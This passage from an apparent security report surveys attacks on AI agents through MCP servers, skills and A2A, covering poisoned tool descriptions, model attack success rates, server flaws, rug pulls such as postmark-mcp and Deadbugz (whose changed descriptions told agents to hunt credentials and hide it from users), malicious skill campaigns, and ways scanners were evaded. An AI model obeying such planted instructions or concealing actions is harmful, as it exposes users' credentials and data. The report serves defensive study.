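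Resistance has therefore improved a great deal against known attacks but much less against an attacker who can practise on the target. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so its September figures no longer describe its newest model. More importantly, all these tests put the attacker's text in results, files or web pages. None repeats MCPTox or MCP-TDP, which put it in a tool description, and Anthropic describes its probes as inspecting tool results. Current models' resistance to poisoned descriptions is much less certain than the low percentages suggest.

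### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

In both description benchmarks, more capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues call inverse scaling and Liu and colleagues call a "Paradox of Capability". They reason that a model that follows instructions more carefully will also follow hostile ones more carefully.

MCPTox's best evidence comes from Qwen3, because the researchers could vary the model's size and its reasoning separately. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training:

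| Qwen3 parameters | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32 billion | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235 billion | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning raised the success rate at every size, by 29.5 points on average. The effect of size is much less clear. Wang and colleagues compare the 32-billion model with the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was the safest of the four, and the largest model was safer than the 32-billion one. The largest uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and if the models are ranked by parameters in use, only the 8-billion model is out of order. Still, four models from one family are too few to establish a general rule.

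The evidence from MCP-TDP is weaker because it relies heavily on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as widely considered the best model at reasoning, but by 2025 that description better fitted models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often against both of these than against GPT-4o.

Both benchmarks may also overstate how well weak models resist attacks, because they count a model as having resisted even if it failed only because it couldn't manage the necessary steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that some less capable models "failed safely". Such a model might be just as easily misled by a simpler attack. An attack works only if the model has some ability to follow instructions, so vulnerability probably rises with capability among weak models, whatever happens among strong ones.

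The pattern disappears among stronger models. Dziemian and colleagues compared each competition model's attack success rate with its score on a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable (correlation −0.31), but with 13 models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Even if the relationship is real, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. A model's developer mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the most robust.

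The effect of reasoning also varies between models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. Against the stronger version of Shade, reasoning cut the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47% but raised it slightly for Opus 5.

Which of Anthropic's 2026 models resists attacks best depends on the setting. Sonnet 5 resisted them better than the larger Opus 5 in coding and in the browser. But when the agents operated a graphical interface with reasoning on, attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Opus 5. A model's resistance seems to depend more on how its developer trains it, and for which settings, than on how capable it is.

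## How common are flaws in the software of MCP servers?

Poisoned descriptions can work even when every tool's code is correct, but MCP servers also contain ordinary programming errors. Suppose the assistant in the invoice example gets a new tool that saves e-mail attachments to an invoice folder. The model copies the file name from the e-mail, so the sender chose it. Several well-known kinds of error then become dangerous:

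- Path traversal. The tool doesn't check that the final file path is still inside the folder, so a hostile name can make it read or overwrite a file elsewhere.
- Command injection. The tool puts the name into a text command for the operating system, which treats part of the name as another command.
- Server-side request forgery. A tool that downloads files doesn't restrict which addresses it contacts. Its requests come from the server's own machine, so they can reach private pages that an outsider can't.

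These errors are decades old, but agents let more people exploit them. The programmer of a local tool might reasonably assume that only the computer's owner will use it, and owners have no reason to attack their own files. But when a model supplies the tool's arguments, they can come from anyone whose text the model has read.

MCP tools list the type of each input, so software can confirm that a file name is text, but this check won't catch a path to the wrong folder, which is also text. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) reports a related gap in six agent frameworks. They did not check whether the model had chosen a tool call or merely copied text that looked like one, so an attacker could control the call's exact arguments.

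*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) found that models often rewrote suspicious arguments into harmless ones, which gives servers some protection. In one case, a hostile argument got through only after several rounds of automated rewording. Server developers can't rely on this protection, because attackers can keep trying.

According to Sun and colleagues, the most reliable fix for command injection is to pass arguments to the operating system separately from the command, so that it never interprets them as commands. Lists of permitted values work only if they are complete, and path checks work only if the tool runs them after it finishes converting the path.

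### Testing tools against their descriptions

Programmers often look for errors with a fuzzer, a program that sends software many unusual inputs and watches for crashes. That misses many of the errors above, because a tool that returns the wrong file usually reports success. Ananto and colleagues therefore built ToFu, a fuzzer that tests whether a tool enforces the restrictions in its own description:

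1. A language model reads the description and selects from 74 prepared checks. If the description says that an input is a file within the workspace, for example, the model should select the check for path traversal.
2. The model writes some starting inputs. For certain checks, it also specifies whether the tool must reject a bad input or may return something harmless, such as an empty list.
3. The fuzzer varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool while keeping their format valid.
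4. Fixed code decides whether the tool broke a restriction. With Python tools, it can see which files, commands and network addresses the tool used. With others, it mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.

The language model chooses which checks to run but doesn't judge the results. Its choice helps avoid false reports. When the researchers ran all 74 checks on every tool, over 90% of the reports about tools that ToFu had not previously flagged were false.

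ToFu tested 273 servers with 3,405 tools and reported 508 candidate vulnerabilities. Removing 103 false positives and 152 duplicates left 253 verified vulnerabilities on 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested. These vulnerabilities affected 343 tools, because one error can affect several tools on the same server.

Most of the 253 flaws were probably minor. In 115 cases a tool returned hostile text without neutralising it, and in 58 it wrote such text to a log. This mainly causes harm if another program later displays or interprets the text. The more serious flaws were 64 cases of path traversal, seven of server-side request forgery, five of data leakage and three of command injection. The remaining flaw was a leftover temporary file. The 79 more serious flaws affected at most 29% of the 273 servers.

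Some flaws damaged the researchers' test machine. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it did not own.

The 273 servers are not typical of all MCP servers. The researchers started with 13,875 records and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of the 1,404 projects that offered tools, most failed to install or needed an account or another service to work, so servers for mail or payroll are probably underrepresented. Many of the 3,405 tools also never ran. Later repeat runs executed only about 1,500 of them, so the 343 affected tools are 10% of those listed but perhaps 23% of those that ran.

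### Tools that are unsafe together

ToFu tests one tool at a time, but two tools can be unsafe together even if each has sensible limits. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The command tool checks the text of a command but not the contents of any file the command runs, so a forbidden operation stored in a file gets past the check.

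Ordinary code analysis misses this because neither tool's code calls the other. The tools are connected only when a model or user calls them in sequence. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such chains. It uses a language model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could produce something the second uses. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, or 462 for 22 tools. Fixed rules then discard any chain that doesn't start with untrusted input and end in a potentially harmful operation.

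The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It reported 27,123 findings, 8,422 of which involved chains, but these were untested predictions. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 servers, which had 150 findings, and tried to reproduce each finding on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains. In all 19, running the last tool alone did not cause the harm.

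The share of findings that are real may not be 83% across all 27,123, because the sampled servers differed from the full collection. They averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, and chains made up 13% of their reports, compared with 31%. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. When the researchers turned off its filters, they confirmed another 44 on the same 100 servers.

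The count also depends on what qualifies as a flaw. One of Zha and colleagues' case studies is a tool that runs any command it receives. Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to run commands, because that is their purpose.

Developers can also disagree about flaws that involve a chain of tools. Zha and colleagues found that a widely used server for controlling a web browser had tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files that could together send a private file to an attacker's website. The upload tool did not adequately restrict which local files it could send. The developer first considered the report out of scope but released a fix about two weeks later.

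### Alerts and confirmed flaws

Most automated alerts turn out to be wrong or unimportant when people check them. The clearest evidence comes from TrendAI's *Hunt Them All*, for which the security company Trend Micro scanned more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories. An agent based on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass meant to remove its mistakes left just over 15,000. From a random sample of 2,287 of these, an agent based on Claude kept 438. The researchers confirmed 93 of those by hand, or 4.1% of the sample.

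TrendAI estimated about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities by applying the 4.1% to its 19,000 repositories. But the 4.1% is a share of alerts, so it should be applied to the roughly 15,000 alerts, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities. These are in somewhat fewer repositories, because some have more than one. TrendAI also says the Claude agent may have discarded up to 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the total to about 1,000.

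The manual review may have set too high a bar for counting flaws in servers used by agents. It dismissed 56% of the 438 cases because the alerts did not account for the code's context. Some of these were flaws in local servers, where an attacker with direct access would already have a more serious way in. That reasoning fails if hostile text can make the model pass a harmful argument to the server, since the attacker then doesn't need direct access. TrendAI acknowledges that some of the dismissed flaws might be exploitable, and 17% of them were types that could let an attacker run code.

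VIPER-MCP sets a much higher standard of proof, confirming a vulnerability only when a hostile request makes an agent call the right tool, reach the vulnerable code and produce a visible effect. Sun and colleagues used it to scan 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which now have CVE identifiers. Even if each was in a different repository, under 0.3% of the repositories scanned had a confirmed vulnerability.

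This figure is a minimum, because VIPER-MCP checks only for path traversal, command injection and server-side request forgery, and it has to get the server running first. On 130 servers with known flaws, it missed ten (7.7%). However, VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaws in 67 of those servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, the miss rate there was 16%.

| Study | Examined | Findings checked | Confirmed flaws |
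|---|---|---|---|
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 working servers | all 508 | 253, after removing duplicates |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | 150 of 27,123 | 124 |
| TrendAI | over 19,000 repositories | 2,287 of about 15,000 | 93 |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | every flaw counted | 106 |

Scanners also give different results for the same servers. Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on their 273 servers, and 206 (75%) were flagged by at least one of the six programs. ToFu flagged 118 and a code review by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, but only 71 servers were on both lists. VIPER-MCP flagged 48 and confirmed attacks on 11. Four of those 11 involved tools meant to run the caller's code, so Ananto and colleagues did not consider them flaws.

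The share of affected servers therefore ranges from under 0.3% to 43%, depending on the study. ToFu's sample is the most relevant to someone choosing a server, because it consists of working projects with some users, while the larger scans include many servers that may have no users. But ToFu's 43% includes many minor flaws. At most 29% of its servers have a serious flaw, and VIPER-MCP's results suggest that far fewer have one that an agent has been shown to trigger.

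### The 92% figure

According to a widely quoted statistic, the risk is far higher for agents connected to several servers. VentureBeat reported that using ten MCP plugins creates "a 92% probability of exploitation". The number comes from the API security company Pynt (2025), which examined 281 popular MCP setups. Pynt found that 72% offered a sensitive capability, 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, and 9% did both, which it classed as high risk.

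Pynt's web page for *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (Yosef) labels 92% of ten-server combinations "high-risk", while a Pynt summary calls the same number "exploitation risk". A combination is high-risk if at least one server accepts untrusted input and at least one, possibly the same one, has a sensitive capability, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

The 92% is almost certainly a calculation. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Pynt did not disclose its formula, but a simple model reproduces the published figures. Suppose that 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% only accept untrusted input, 9% do both and 6% do neither. If an agent's *n* servers are a random selection, the chance of a high-risk combination is

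*P*(*n*) = 1 − (0.78ⁿ + 0.19ⁿ − 0.06ⁿ)

Here 0.78 is the share of servers that don't accept untrusted input, and 0.19 is the share without a sensitive capability. The last term corrects for double-counting servers that have neither trait.

But this treats the 72%, 13% and 9% as separate groups. Pynt's press release describes the 9% as servers that combine both traits, which means they should already be part of the 72% and the 13%. The formula then becomes

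*P*(*n*) = 1 − (0.87ⁿ + 0.28ⁿ − 0.24ⁿ)

and the risk is considerably lower:

| Servers | Published figure | Separate groups | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% |

Either the press release describes the groups inaccurately or the calculation counts the 9% more than once.

The assumption that servers are chosen at random is also unrealistic. Anyone who connects a mailbox and a calendar has both traits with two servers, while a company that connects ten internal databases may have no untrusted input at all. Pynt also defines a sensitive capability broadly enough to include basic file operations.

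*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looked only for tools that take in outside text, read private data or send data out. Of 1,360 servers, 370 (27%) had at least one such tool, but only two had all three kinds. An agent connected to several servers could still have all three.

Pynt demonstrated real attacks, including one in which a crafted e-mail led an agent to run code. These show that a high-risk combination can be dangerous, but not how often attacks succeed, which also depends on whether anyone attacks, whether the model follows the malicious instructions, and whether a person has to approve the action.

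### Three disclosed flaws

Public vulnerability records include flaws in MCP servers and in the software around them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 116 results from a search for MCP-related CVE entries directly concerned open-source MCP servers. Three of the best-known cases have quite different causes.

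MCP Inspector is Anthropic's program for testing servers during development. The part of it that can start local servers did not authenticate requests, so a malicious web page open in a developer's browser could use it to run commands on the developer's computer. Oligo Security found this flaw, CVE-2025-49596. Version 0.14.1 fixed it by requiring a secret token for each session and checking where requests come from.

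The program mcp-remote lets clients designed for local servers connect to remote ones. During sign-in, it accepted a web address from the remote server and passed it to the operating system without adequate checks, so a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine. VentureBeat reports that this flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, and that users had downloaded the program more than 500,000 times. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. Checking tool arguments would not have helped, because the hostile input came from a server and the vulnerable program was on the client's side.

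The most recent case is Langflow, an open-source agent builder that can offer its workflows as MCP tools. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that IBM disclosed two flaws on 28 October, both with a severity score of 9.8. CVE-2026-93680 lets a caller bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets a caller without an account run code.

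By default, Langflow automatically logged users in as administrators. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) traces the authentication bypass to an incomplete earlier fix for this feature. In Trent's reconstruction, an attacker could use the administrator access to run code through a workflow.

Langflow 1.13.0 fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still has both flaws, so installing the latest 1.12 release was not enough. Neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities at the end of October, although six earlier Langflow flaws were.

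### Who controls the configuration?

In April 2026, OX Security claimed that MCP has a design flaw in how it launches local servers. A host's configuration names the program to start for each local server, and MCP's official development kits start whatever program it names. Anthropic replied that this is expected behaviour and that developers who use the kits are responsible for controlling what goes into the configuration.

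Whether this is a flaw depends on who can write the configuration. If users write it on their own computers, starting the named program is no different from opening it by hand. But if a company runs a website where customers build agents, a customer who can edit the configuration can choose which programs run on the company's machine. A prompt injection could have a similar effect if the agent can edit its own configuration file.

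Two flaws in Langflow show how hard this can be for developers to control. Langflow checked MCP settings in some places but, according to IBM, did not check configuration files that users uploaded, so a user with an ordinary account could run code (CVE-2026-7755). Langflow was also meant to accept certain configuration changes only from the same machine, but it relied on information the caller could fake. IBM (2026) reported the second flaw in August, with a fix in version 1.11.3.

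Anthropic is right that a development kit usually can't tell who wrote a configuration. A built-in list of forbidden commands would not solve the problem, because such lists can have gaps. Langflow had lists of dangerous settings, and IBM has disclosed flaws caused by gaps in them. But OX Security's point about defaults is reasonable, since every developer who accepts configurations from other people has to build the same protection and may get it wrong. A kit could at least require the application to approve each program explicitly before it starts. Developers would then have a clear place to make the check, though they would still have to decide which programs to allow.

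## Can malicious plugins be kept out?

Developers will usually fix a mistake once someone points it out, but a malicious plugin already does what its publisher wants, so someone else has to catch it. That could be the store that lists the plugin, the user who installs it, or a program that detects when it changes.

### Who checks a plugin, and when?

Plugins had to pass both automated and human review before OpenAI listed them in its ChatGPT plugin store, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's computer, and the plugin could offer only the operations listed in a file that reviewers could read. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

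Review did not remove every concern about ChatGPT plugins. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 evaluation by Iqbal and others that raised privacy and safety concerns because outside developers wrote the plugins and because of reliance on the plugins' written descriptions. Review also can't guarantee how a provider's server will behave later. The paper cites a study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that the software behind a skill could change after approval.

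The channels in use today mostly let anyone publish:

| Channel | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin store (closed 2024) | OpenAI, by machine and by hand | Before publication |
| Package registries such as npm and PyPI | Security companies and volunteers | Mostly after publication |
| MCP directories | Often nobody | No standard point |
| ClawHub (skills) | Automated scanners, since February 2026 | Before a skill enters the catalogue |
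| skills.sh (skills) | Scanners from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket | Results appear with the listing |
| SkillsMP and skills.rest (skills) | No scanner | Never |

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names Smithery, MCP.so and Glama as MCP directories that had not yet set up robust auditing. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious test server without review.

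ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. At first, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill there by uploading one instruction file. The marketplace added scanning after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that another marketplace, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files and has no scanner.

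### What approval at installation covers

A user who approves a plugin approves it as it is that day. Several things can change afterwards:

- The plugin's code. A remote server's operator can replace it at any time. For local servers, Zhao and colleagues note that the settings a publisher supplies can make the host fetch the newest version at every launch.
- Its tool descriptions. A server sends these to the client afresh, and can send different ones next time.
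- Other packages it depends on. If the plugin doesn't fix their versions, a later release can bring in hostile code without any change to the plugin's own files.
- Web pages it tells the agent to read.

Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull". Padilla notes that the work that formally defined this attack did not measure it on a large scale. Most of what is known comes from demonstrations, such as the WhatsApp one in 2025, and a handful of recorded cases.

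### postmark-mcp

Postmark sends e-mail for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published a package on npm called "postmark-mcp", which was copied from Postmark's MCP server. Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm.

According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing e-mail to an outside address. The attacker did not need to mislead a model, because the agent called an ordinary e-mail tool, which reported success. The registry did not check whether the publisher had any right to use Postmark's name, and nobody had to approve the new version before it reached users.

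The postmark-mcp package seems to have turned malicious within days of its first upload, though Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious software, dates from 26 September.

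Koi identified no individual victims, and its figure of about 300 affected organisations is a guess. Koi took 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation. Paubox counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, which presumably includes clean versions and repeat downloads.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. The deletion stopped new installations but left existing copies running.

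### Deadbugz

In August 2026, Pillar Security found a server that behaved well until someone had used it for a while. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated software projects within about 75 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the attacker's remote server to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden local script, and two were directory listings.

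The server offered two harmless-looking tools, for formatting and summarising text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned different tool descriptions and prompt templates. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for passwords and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers saw the change after sending only harmless text, and it matched the server's public source code.

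A reviewer who listed the tools and tried one would have found nothing wrong. The flaw was in any client that accepted the new descriptions without comparing them with the ones the user had approved.

When Fogel reviewed the 23 requests, 19 had been closed without being merged and four were still open. Fogel reports no victims. Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that attackers now try this method, but not that it has worked.

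### Malicious skills

Attackers have had much more success with skills. In early February 2026, Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc (The Hacker News, 2026). Those skills included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was actually a program for stealing passwords from Macs.

Later counts vary widely. Koi raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand, in an older copy of the marketplace, and left some of its scanner's flags unreviewed for lack of time.

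Duplicates inflate such totals. Yang and colleagues examined 703 public-registry skills that other researchers had labelled malicious. Removing duplicates left 193, and they judged 148 of those to be malicious. The 1,184 listings probably represent far fewer distinct attacks.

They also don't show how many people installed the skills. One of the few installation figures comes from Snyk, which found that a renamed copy of a skill ClawHub had removed on 3 February already had nearly 100 installations.

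ClawHub's scanners did not keep out every malicious skill. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that users could still download between February and May. Two installed password-stealing software. A third hid its malicious text in a file too large for many scanners to process, and it was still available in mid-May although another company had exposed it in March. The other two contained no conventional malware. One steered users with financial questions towards links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

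The problem is not confined to ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that all advertised security checks.

The largest recorded campaign took place on skills.sh in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The skills were clean copies when they first appeared on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker changed a set-up guide that the skills referred to, so that agents following it would run credential-stealing software. The skills stayed up until 2 August. Two Python packages from the same attacker were up for much less time because outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

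By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. That total can't be used as a count of victims because it combines installs of several skills that referred to one another, doesn't count unique users, and includes installs from before the change. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials. The hosting companies removed the skills within 12 hours of its report, but copies may remain on users' machines and in other catalogues.

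### The AIR experiment

A skill can also turn malicious without any change to its own files. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm AIR published a skill that directed agents to follow set-up instructions on a web page the researchers could rewrite at any time. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanners AIR tried read only the files in the package, not the page, and all of them passed the skill.

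AIR also made the skill look reputable by getting it accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, so that the skill appeared to share those stars. Li and colleagues write that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents, but The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports only that the skill reached about that many, by AIR's own account.

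The same researchers scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on at least one outside source of instructions that might change. Most of these skills are presumably harmless, since linking to current documentation is good practice for an honest author.

### Pinning, comparison, signing and renewed consent

Version pinning keeps the host on one exact version of a plugin. It would have protected anyone who had pinned a clean version of postmark-mcp. But it also blocks fixes, so a user who had pinned an old version of mcp-remote would have kept the flaw that let a malicious server run commands. Pinning doesn't protect against a plugin that was malicious from the start, as most of the ClawHavoc skills seem to have been.

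Comparing definitions is meant to catch servers that change the definitions they send the model. When the user approves a server, the client computes a fingerprint of its tool names, descriptions and inputs, using a hash function such as SHA-256. It does so again whenever the server resends its definitions. If even one character has changed, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. This check would have exposed Deadbugz after the third call, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, whose code changed without any change to the description. It also can't cover tool results, which are supposed to differ from one call to the next.

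Signing lets a client check who published a plugin and whether anyone has altered it since. If npm or the client had required a signature from Postmark for anything using its name, the impostor could not have provided one. But a signature does not show that the publisher is honest. The same developer could have validly signed version 1.0.16 under another name. Signing was still only a proposal at ClawHub when Koc and colleagues described its checks.

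| Case | Pinning a clean version | Comparing tool definitions | Verifying the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Stops it | Misses it | Exposes the false name |
| Deadbugz | No help, since the remote code already contained the change | Detects it | Helps only if the client refuses unknown publishers |
| skills.sh, July 2026 | Stops it for people who installed before 11 July | Does not apply, though comparing the skill's files would detect it | Exposes the false name |
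| AIR's test skill | Misses it | Misses it | Helps only if the client refuses unknown publishers |

Fogel recommends that a client show the user any change to an approved server's definitions and ask for consent again before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. For skills, Li and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a fingerprint of the files, so that a modified skill loses its permission. These measures don't determine whether a change is harmful, and asking for consent again leaves that judgment to the user.

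Legitimate plugins change often, and people who face constant approval requests tend to accept them without reading. Li and colleagues therefore propose asking for approval only when a change is large enough to matter. A threshold based on the amount of altered text would have missed the malicious change to postmark-mcp, which was one line long. A better trigger would be a new ability, such as contacting another address, but then the client needs a record of what the plugin could do before, and skills don't have to declare this in any binding way.

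### How well do scanners work?

Scanners could take some of this burden off users. The first careful test, from September 2025, was discouraging. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. The first, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly examines descriptions and the flow of data between tools, so it missed attacks in code and settings. It also had to start each server, so malicious start-up code could run before the scan finished.

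Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did better because it used a language model to read the code. It caught all ten servers in each of three categories where the harm was in the code, but none in two categories that relied on misleading descriptions of a server or its data. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Zhao and colleagues reported no results for harmless servers, so their test doesn't measure false alarms.

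In *Rethinking MCP Security*, the study in which scanners called 96.89% of MCP servers risky, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms. They collected 64,611 distinct servers, got more than 37,000 running, and checked a sample of the scanners' alerts by hand. Fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

A more recent MCP scanner, from Cisco, did no better. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested it on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so it was no more likely to raise an alert for a tampered server than for a safe one. The test used only the scanner's built-in text patterns, which check the list of tools and can't detect altered code. Code analysers such as the one from Zha and colleagues are more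 accurate, but they are designed to find accidental flaws in servers presumed to be honest.

Scanners for skills are now much better than this. Yang and colleagues tested six on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Where a scanner uses a language model, the table gives its result with the model that produced the best overall score:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
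|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security, fixed rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own engine, fixed rules only | 92.6% | 0% |

The most accurate tool, skill-vetter, came from the community, and no marketplace had adopted it. With Qwen3.6, it took 78 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so expense is a poor reason not to use it.

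Most of the false alarms occurred because the scanners did not take a skill's purpose into account. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent a key to the company that had issued the key, which is the normal way to sign in to such services. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses across three models, the scanner detected the malicious behaviour but then dismissed it.

A false-alarm rate of 6.3% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how rare malicious skills are. If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its alerts that are correct is

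*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For skill-vetter, *r* is 0.930 and *f* is 0.063. In Koi's February audit, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, so *p* was about 0.12 and 67% of alerts would have been correct. By 31 May, ClawHub's automated verdicts classed only 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious. With *p* at about 0.003, only 4% of alerts would be correct. As a marketplace gets cleaner, a larger share of the same scanner's alerts is false, and users have more reason to ignore them.

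Yang and colleagues found that the scanner SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of about 84,600 skills on the ClawHub marketplace. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that two other scanners flagged 36% and 42% of skills there. Few of the flagged skills are likely to be malicious. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for NVIDIA or OpenClaw, reply that SkillSpector's findings are advice about how much damage a skill could do and should not block it on their own. That fairly describes its purpose, but users who see "do not install" on nearly half the catalogue will probably start to ignore the warnings.

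Scanners often flag different skills, which limits the benefit of running several. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills ClawHub classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Because the scanners look for different things, requiring them to agree would let most malicious skills through, and blocking every skill flagged by any of them would remove a large part of the marketplace.

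Human reviewers can settle only some of these cases. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 skills that a newer detector had flagged. They judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were security-testing tools, which can be legitimate or malicious depending on who uses them. The reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121.

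## What changes when agents connect to other agents?

A reviewer can read a skill's files before anyone uses it, but an agent that hands work to another company's agent can often check only a short description written by that company beforehand. The main protocol for these connections is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Granados, IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026.

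### How A2A works

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a company that offers an agent publishes an agent card, a file with the agent's name, description, skills, web addresses and sign-in requirements. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. A client, which is often another agent, fetches the card and decides whether the agent suits the job.
2. The client signs in by one of the methods on the card and sends a message describing the work.
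3. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, a record with its own identifier and status. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for permission.
4. The remote agent returns the result, such as a document or a set of figures.

A calendar tool normally runs fixed code on inputs the model chose. A remote agent gets a goal, usually in ordinary language, and works out how to reach it. It may use its own tools or delegate part of the job to a third agent, and the client can't see any of this. This "opaque execution" is a principle of A2A because it lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that the client therefore can't verify what the remote agent does with the task or with any credentials it collects. This differs from MCP only in degree, since the operator of a remote MCP server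 can also hide a model behind a tool.

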